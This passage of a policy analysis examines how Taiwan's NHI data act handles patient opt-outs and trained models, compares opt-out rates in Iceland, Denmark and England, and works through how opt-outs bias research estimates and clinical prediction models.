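Under Article 18, an opt-out does not apply retroactively. Suppose Margaret Ellis, the invented patient, is insured in Taiwan, and a university hospital in Taipei wins approval on 1 September 2027 to train a model that predicts liver disease. If she opts out on 10 September, the insurer must mark her record by 10 October.

If the insurer prepares the hospital's data on 1 December, a literal reading of Article 18 excludes her record, because after the mark the insurer may not supply it to anyone for research. The European Health Data Space would include her record on the same dates, because an opt-out there does not affect permits already granted. Taiwan's rule protects patients better on this point, unless the ministry's regulations define "retroactively" in a way that exempts every project approved earlier.

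If the insurer had supplied the data on 15 September, the hospital could probably go on using her record. The insurer could still delete her rows overnight, because the hospital's staff work on the insurer's machines in a room the insurer controls. The usual justification, that the data have already gone, therefore doesn't apply. The remaining reason to keep her record is the scientific one behind the European cutoff, which is weak for a model the hospital intends to retrain every year.

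Once the hospital has finished the model, Ellis has no claim on it under the Act. Nobody has to retrain it, try machine unlearning or tell her that it was trained on her record. Her opt-out would keep her record out of any new data the insurer supplies for the next version. If the hospital asks only to extend the project and reuses its old data, the Act does not clearly exclude her record.

### Are weights "results"?

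Two requirements in the Act could still restrict a finished model, although neither mentions models. Article 14 forbids results that identify anyone and bars the applicant from using results outside the approved project. Article 25 requires people to destroy insurance data they obtained before the Act.

The promulgated Chinese text of Article 14 refers to the results obtained from the use, which in ordinary language would include a trained model. The application form in the interim directions supports this reading, because it lists AI models among a project's expected benefits, alongside papers and policy advice. Article 15 also makes more sense if results include things a hospital can sell.

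The insurer's questions and answers on the Act, however, allow only aggregated data or the results of statistical analysis to leave its centre, and an earlier leaflet mentioned only statistical results. It isn't obvious that model weights count as either. The interim directions did cover models, but the wording is ambiguous. Researchers may not take out "files, models and parameters" containing original files. If "containing original files" describes only the files, no model may leave. If it describes all three, a model may leave as long as it doesn't contain original data.

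The looser meaning is more likely, since applicants are asked whether they will publish their model, which would be an odd question if the model could never leave the building. But the staff who check exports would then have to decide whether a model's weights contain patients' records. That would be difficult, because it requires tests for memorisation and the directions don't specify any. The committee must consider the risk that someone could re-identify patients from a project's results, but it does so before training, when there is no model to test.

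Article 13 of the Act leaves the ministry to list, by regulation, what researchers may not remove. That regulation is the natural place to specify whether they may remove model weights and what tests the weights must pass first.

If weights do count as results, a hospital with approval to predict liver disease could not adapt the model to predict addiction without going back to the committee. Nothing in the European regulation ties a finished model to its original purpose so directly. The English version of Article 14 also bars results that identify someone "directly or indirectly", while the Chinese refers only to data that can identify a person. An applicant who breaks the rule faces a fine of NT$500,000 to NT$2.5 million and an order to stop or correct the use. But Article 14 binds the applicant, and the Act does not specify what happens when a company buys the model and puts it to another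 use.

Article 25 probably does not cover model weights. It applies to "NHI data", which Article 3 defines as data that the insurer collects and processes to run the insurance, and the insurer does not collect or process the weights of a hospital's model. A patient could argue that a model which reproduces her record word for word still contains the insurer's data, but she would have to prove it, and she could not easily get access to the model to do so.

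Article 25 will most likely affect copies of data that researchers got under older, looser arrangements. The ministry told legislators that applicants now have no data to destroy, because they can take out only results. Older projects may continue under the new rules on review, secure premises, results and payments. Agencies may keep their old data for statutory duties, but anyone else who fails to destroy old data faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million.

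The same gap appears in the penalty for using the data without approval. Article 22 provides for a fine of up to NT$10 million (US$318,000, according to Taiwan News), a one-year ban on applications, and the destruction of the data. It does not provide for the destruction of a model trained on the data, though a valuable model could be worth far more than the fine. European regulators can order the destruction of both.

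### The Act against the judgment

The court had found the exemption for research constitutional, so the legislature had to answer only the other three rulings.

| What the court found missing | What the Act provides | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory rules on storing, transferring and supplying the data | Named bodies, purposes, applicants, review and penalties | Leaves eight subjects to ministry regulations |
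| A right to stop secondary use, with its procedure, effect and exceptions | Articles 17 to 19 | Agencies' statutory duties always override it |
| Independent supervision | An advisory council | The ministry appoints it |

The Act meets the first demand fairly well. It specifies who holds the data, who may request them and for what purposes, which Iceland's parliament had not done for its database. The eight regulations cover important matters, including how the insurer codes records, how sensitive each type of data is and what may leave the secure premises. Officials can change these regulations without going back to the legislature, but they can no longer add a new class of applicant or a new purpose.

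Article 8 allows secondary use for purposes as broad as "promoting academic research and development." Research into removing age spots, an example Justice Yang Hui-chin gave, would qualify. The ministry assured legislators that secondary use must serve an exceptionally important public interest, the standard the court had applied, but Article 8 does not require this. The court had also expected an independent supervisor to test each study strictly. The Act instead gives that work to committees convened by the ministry and the insurer, and both of these bodies hold the data and want researchers to use it.

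The right to stop the use of one's records is the Act's clearest achievement. Anyone can exercise it at any time, for some or all of their records, and the statute sets out the two exceptions. The court had also asked legislators to weigh the importance of a use against the loss of privacy before overriding a refusal. The exception for statutory duties applies however minor the duty is, without that weighing.

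Supervision is the weakest part of the law. At least three-quarters of the advisory council's members must come from outside government, including patient and human rights groups. But the ministry chooses them for renewable two-year terms, and the council mostly advises. The council also handles disputes over opt-outs, so a patient whose request fails takes her complaint to a body appointed by the ministry, one of the two institutions that supply her data. The ministry said it would give a seat to the Personal Data Protection Commission, the planned general regulator. Independent supervision of the insurance database will depend on that commission's own powers, which the Act does not define.

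## Opt-out rates and their effect on the data

On 31 May 2026, 5.62% of patients in England had a National Data Opt-out. A gap of that size barely changes most national figures, but it can distort research on one neighbourhood, a rare disease or a link between two illnesses. Officials told Taiwan's Constitutional Court that withdrawals would bias the data, which is a good argument for some studies but not for the whole database. Low opt-out rates are weak evidence that everyone else agrees, because many people don't know they can refuse.

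### What the rates count

Published rates are hard to compare because each scheme let people refuse something different.

| Scheme | What an objection stopped | Date | Share who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, health sector database | Transfer of the person's records to the planned database | Late 1999 | About 6% |
| Denmark, "researcher protection" | Invitations from researchers, but not use of the records | 2014 | About 16% |
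| England, Type 1 | GP records leaving the practice, except for care | March 2025 | 3.3% |
| England, National Data Opt-out | Use of confidential information for research and planning | 31 May 2026 | 5.62% |

The Icelandic figure dates from about a year after parliament passed the database law, when advertising and campaigners had made the plan well known. In polls, 11% of people had said they would opt out, nearly twice the share who did. Snaedal (2002), in *The ethics of health sector databases*, wrote for the Icelandic Medical Association, which led the opposition. He pointed out that patients had to object in writing, so only the most concerned would opt out. Nobody could object on behalf of most patients with dementia or mental illness.

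Denmark's scheme had the highest rate and did the least to protect records. From 1995, Danes could stop researchers from finding them in the national population register and inviting them to join studies, but researchers could still analyse their data. Nordfalk and Hoeyer (2020), in *The rise and fall of an opt-out system*, counted 903,779 people on the list when parliament abolished it in 2014. Most had joined after 2000, when local authorities added a tick-box to the form people must fill in when they move house. The form explained the scheme in 35 words on the back, and one person could tick the box for a whole household. About a quarter of those on the list were under 18. Officials removed the box in 2007, but the list remained until researchers persuaded parliament that it threatened representative studies.

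Denmark also has a register for people who don't want researchers to use their stored tissue samples. Fewer than 500 of 5.7 million people had joined it, according to *Newborn dried blood spot samples in Denmark*, and nobody knows whether the others were willing or had never heard of it. A box on a compulsory form produced an opt-out rate more than a thousand times higher than this register, which people must seek out.

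NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* calculates the opt-out rate by dividing the number of living patients who have opted out by the number registered with a GP. This can understate the rate, because GP lists include some people who have died or who appear at two practices. Piel, Parkes and colleagues noted in *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (2018) that GPs had 58.9 million registered patients in December 2017, when England had about 55.8 million residents.

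England's opt-out rate rose slowly from 2.17% in April 2016, under the old Type 2 opt-out, to 2.77% at the end of May 2021. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs in the next month, as the planned GP data collection approached, which took the rate to 4.97%. It reached 5.39% by November 2021 and has risen only slightly since. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reported that the minister James Frith had told MPs of roughly 60,000 more opt-outs in four months. These amount to about 0.1% of registered patients, and Frith linked them to mistrust of Palantir, an American company that supplies data software to the NHS.

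Many of those who objected in June 2021 probably wanted to keep their GP records out of the new collection, which only a Type 1 objection could do. Yet medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026) gives a Type 1 rate of 3.07% in December 2017 and only 3.3% in March 2025. The group blames NHS England for publicising only the national opt-out. The Type 1 figure is uncertain, since Merron told Parliament that nobody records these objections centrally. medConfidential took its number from NHS England's monitoring of GP contracts.

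Taiwan's insurer did not give the number of objectors in the questions and answers it issued in December 2025. In 2022 the Taipei Times warned that mass opt-outs might harm health decisions and drug development, citing England's million refusals in a month.

### Who opts out

The 2021 rise in opt-outs changed both how many people were missing from English data and who they were. The table compares NHS Digital's count among hospital outpatients in 2015–16, which Piel and colleagues report, with the later count by Tazare and colleagues.

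| Group | Type 2, outpatients, 2015–16 | National Data Opt-out, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.03% | 5.53% |
| Men | 2.68% | 4.41% |
| People in their 20s | 2.48% | 5.70% |
| People in their 70s | 3.81% | 5.48% |
| Black patients | 4.61% | Not published |
| White patients | 2.87% | Not published |
| Asian patients | 1.91% | Not published |

In the earlier data, older people objected more often. By June 2021, people in their thirties had the highest objection rate, 6.37%. A correction based on the earlier objectors would have been wrong for the later ones.

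Opt-out rates seem to vary little with poverty. Piel and colleagues found somewhat lower rates in the most deprived areas, while Tazare and colleagues found no clear pattern. Rates vary much more by location. In June 2021 the rate was 2.31% in Doncaster and 11.35% in Oldham, two northern English towns.

Some of this variation probably comes from GP practices. In December 2017, 24 practices had Type 2 rates above 50%. Piel and colleagues thought it very unlikely that more than 90% of patients at a large practice had each asked to opt out. medConfidential says fewer than ten practices account for 10% of all Type 1 objections. It suggests that some ask every new patient directly because NHS England's registration form doesn't offer the choice.

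### Asking people to opt in

Opt-in consent usually leaves out more people than opt-out consent and makes the data less representative. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies that reused people's medical records. In the only randomised comparison, Australian researchers wrote to 1,129 new mothers about linking their babies' vaccination and hospital records. Half were asked to opt in, and 21% did. The other half were included unless they opted out, and 4.4% did, leaving 95.6%.

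Mothers with university degrees were more than three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16, and mothers aged 40 or over were four times as likely as those under 25. Among mothers who were included unless they refused, the researchers found no significant differences by age, education or income.

The other opt-in studies reported consent rates from 19% to 99%, and much depended on how researchers asked. Consent averaged about 57% for requests by post and about 86% for spoken requests. A health service that asked at the clinic might therefore get a much higher consent rate than the Australian trial suggests, although it would still miss patients who never came in.

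A register can miss many of the sickest patients even when most people consent. About 90% of New Zealanders with invasive breast cancer agreed to join a research register. Among those who didn't, 13% had cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, compared with 3% of those who did. By these figures, the register missed about 125 of some 370 patients with advanced cancer, or one in three, and would show 3% of patients as having advanced disease when the true share was 4%. Staff may never have asked some of the missing patients, who would probably have been included under an opt-out system.

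Much less evidence exists on whether illness makes people opt out. In a Minnesota study, 3.2% of 2,463 patients refused to let researchers review their records. Those who refused were older than the rest but not significantly sicker or healthier. With fewer than 80 refusals, though, the study could have detected only a large difference in health.

### How a gap changes a figure

Suppose that 10% of a population of 100,000 has a disease. If 5,000 people opt out and 20% of them have the disease, 9,000 of the remaining 95,000 have it, and a researcher would find a rate of 9.47% instead of 10%. If 25,000 people opt out and 20% of them have the disease, 5,000 of the remaining 75,000 have it, and the researcher would find a rate of 6.67%, which is a third too low.

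In general, if p is the true rate, q is the share who opt out and r is the rate of illness among them, the researcher finds:

(p − qr) / (1 − q)

The error is q(r − p) / (1 − q). It is zero if the people who opt out are as healthy as everyone else, however many opt out. A low opt-out rate limits the error even if r is unknown. With 5,000 people missing, the researcher in the first example can be sure that the true rate is between 9%, if none of them is ill, and 14%, if all of them are. With 25,000 missing, the range is 5% to 30%.

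Losing people at random still makes small changes harder to detect. Tazare and colleagues imagined a study of 10 million adults in whom a rare cancer had risen from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 a year. With complete records, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of people opted out and to 71% if 20% did.

Opt-outs more easily distort research on the link between two conditions. Tazare and colleagues simulated 10 million people, of whom 10% had anxiety and 1% a rare cancer, with no connection between the two. When only one condition affected opting out, the result stayed correct but became less precise. When both did, the data could show a connection that didn't exist.

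For example, suppose that 5% of people with neither anxiety nor the cancer opt out, 10% of those with one and 20% of those with both. About 5.6% of the population would then opt out, almost exactly England's rate. In the remaining records, 0.89% of people with anxiety have the cancer, compared with 0.95% of everyone else, although the true figure is 1% for both groups. Anxiety would appear to protect against the cancer, and in a dataset this large the difference would easily pass a standard statistical test. These opt-out rates are invented, and the real differences between groups may be smaller.

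The risk is greatest in studies of small areas. Piel and colleagues work in a unit that investigates disease near possible hazards such as airports and incinerators. It had found more strokes and heart disease in the noisiest neighbourhoods around Heathrow, where more residents were from ethnic minorities. Because opt-out rates vary by district and ethnicity, missing records could create a false link between noise and disease in a similar study today, or hide a real one. Piel and colleagues support the opt-out but want an exemption for public health research on non-infectious diseases.

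medConfidential replies that the warnings of damage are always hypothetical. The pandemic GP dataset left out everyone with a Type 1 objection, and the group argues that researchers would have publicised any harm. This is reasonable evidence against ruin, but researchers can't easily notice a bias caused by records they never receive. There is firmer support in the research databases that exclude objectors, which were broadly representative of the British population by age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity up to May 2021. The opt-out rate nearly doubled the following month.

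### What weighting can repair

Researchers can correct some gaps by weighting, which counts each remaining record from an under-represented group as more than one person. In the first example, suppose that half of the 100,000 people are under 50, with a disease rate of 5%, and half are 50 or older, with a rate of 15%. Suppose also that all 5,000 objectors are in the older half.

| | People left | Ill people left | Weight | Ill people after weighting |
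|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 2,500 |
| 50 and over | 45,000 | 6,500 | 1.11 | 7,222 |
| Total | 95,000 | 9,000 | | 9,722 |

Weighting raises the estimate from 9.47% to 9.72%, which removes about half the error. It corrects for the number of older people who opted out but treats them as no sicker than the older people who stayed. In this example, 20% of those who opted out had the disease, compared with 15% of their whole age group. If their rate had also been 15%, weighting would have given exactly 10%.

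Researchers can weight the remaining data by age, sex and area because NHS England publishes opt-out rates for those groups. They don't have the health records of people who opted out, so they can't weight by illness. Tazare and colleagues conclude that researchers probably can't recover unbiased estimates of the links between conditions.

An agency that holds the complete records can directly measure the error that opt-outs cause. NHS Digital published comparisons of hospital totals for 2017–18 with and without objectors, broken down by age, ethnicity, diagnosis and type of operation, and it tells each recipient of data how many patients it removed. A researcher could use such totals to correct a disease rate, but the agency has to count objectors' records to produce them, which would not satisfy someone who objects to any use. In Europe, if Misek and colleagues are right that access bodies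 must remove objectors before calculating a statistic, producing a correction table might require the exception for public bodies.

Many English studies have no gap to correct, because NHS Digital left objectors' records in the coded data that it classed as anonymised.

### What a model learns from the gap

A model trained on incomplete records would learn the same errors. In the first example, 10% of ill people and 4.4% of healthy people opt out. If only illness affects their choice, a model trained on the remaining records will underestimate everyone's odds of having the disease by about 6%. A patient whose true risk is 40% will get an estimate of 38.6%. If 25% of the population opts out, the same patient's estimate falls to 30%, which could change a doctor's decision.

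The usual tests could miss this. The model would still rank patients in the right order, so its AUC would not change. If the developer tested it on records from the same registry, the same people would be missing, so the estimates would look accurate. A developer who knew the true disease rate could correct them easily, unless the reasons for opting out varied with age, district and illness together.

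Delphi-2M was trained only on data from volunteers, who differ from the general population far more than a registry missing 5.62% of patients would. Yet it was only slightly less accurate on average when Shmatko and colleagues tested it on Danish residents, although its errors were larger for some diseases, such as septicaemia. This suggests that an opt-out at England's rate would probably do little harm to models that rank patients by their risk of common diseases.

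### Acceptance or ignorance

In a May 2026 survey of 1,279 British adults, 36% didn't know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. Yet 27% thought they had already opted out, nearly five times the official rate. The official rate covers only England, while the survey covered the whole United Kingdom, but most of these people must still be mistaken. If they had all opted out, the rate would be slightly above the 25% in the second example.

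Understanding Patient Data also reports that people who said they had opted out were more confident than average in the NHS's data protection and more supportive of using patient data to develop digital tools. It interprets opting out as informed caution. That may be true, but most of these people probably hadn't actually opted out.

Other evidence also points to confusion. In *Perceptions of anonymised data use and awareness of the NHS data opt-out*, 31.8% of respondents knew about the national opt-out (53% of NHS staff and 16.7% of members of the public). The question described the opt-out as a way to refuse the use of anonymised data, which it doesn't cover. NHS England's *Cohort 3 the opt out landscape and patient choice*, a report on discussions with the public, calls the current arrangements complex and potentially confusing.

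Some people who run these systems are wary of making the opt-out too visible. Researchers at Ghent University interviewed 27 health data experts from 23 European countries for *The European Health Data Space* (2026). Some experts wanted every citizen to get a letter, while others feared that heavy publicity would cause a surge of refusals. One wanted the opt-out to be simple and easy to reach, but not "too much in your face". An agency that keeps its opt-out rate low by saying little can't cite that rate as evidence of public support.

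More publicity would not necessarily lead to mass refusal. medConfidential cites polls in which nearly half of people say they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the current rules, but in Iceland only about half of those who said they would opt out had done so a year later. The Australian trial is more informative because it recorded what people did. About 21% of mothers opted in to the linkage when they had to act to allow it, and about 4% of those in the other group opted out when they had to act to prevent it. The groups were similar, so roughly three-quarters of mothers would probably have done nothing under either rule. Their silence is poor evidence of refusal or agreement, although it was counted as refusal in the first group and agreement in the second.

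People may also give up on objecting because the process is hard. The best recent reporting on this comes from the United States, where hospitals and clinics exchange records through networks, mainly so that doctors can treat patients who move between them. These networks are not a national registry, and refusing to join one is not the same as refusing research, but they still help show how difficult objecting can be.

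*The form asked my permission to share my health data* (The Markup, 2026) describes the journalist Alex Rosenblat's attempt to register with a clinic in Virginia. The privacy notice offered an opt-out but had no link to the form, and the website would not let her continue until she clicked "I accept". She had to email the clinic's management company, which agreed to opt her out before the appointment. New York and Florida require explicit consent before providers share records through data-sharing networks, while Maryland and Arizona let providers share by default if they tell patients and offer an opt-out.

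Rosenblat went on to register at 25 clinics and hospitals in seven states. In The Markup's *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out* (2026), she describes trying to find out how to refuse one Ohio hospital's uses of her records, which took 26 steps, a notary and a flight to Las Vegas. She chose difficult cases and was unusually persistent, so her experience doesn't show how most patients fare. But a hospital that counted only completed opt-outs would have recorded almost none, however many patients wanted to opt out. Lior Strahilevitz, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told The Markup that in other privacy disputes, courts have refused to recognise an opt-out that is possible in theory but too burdensome in practice.
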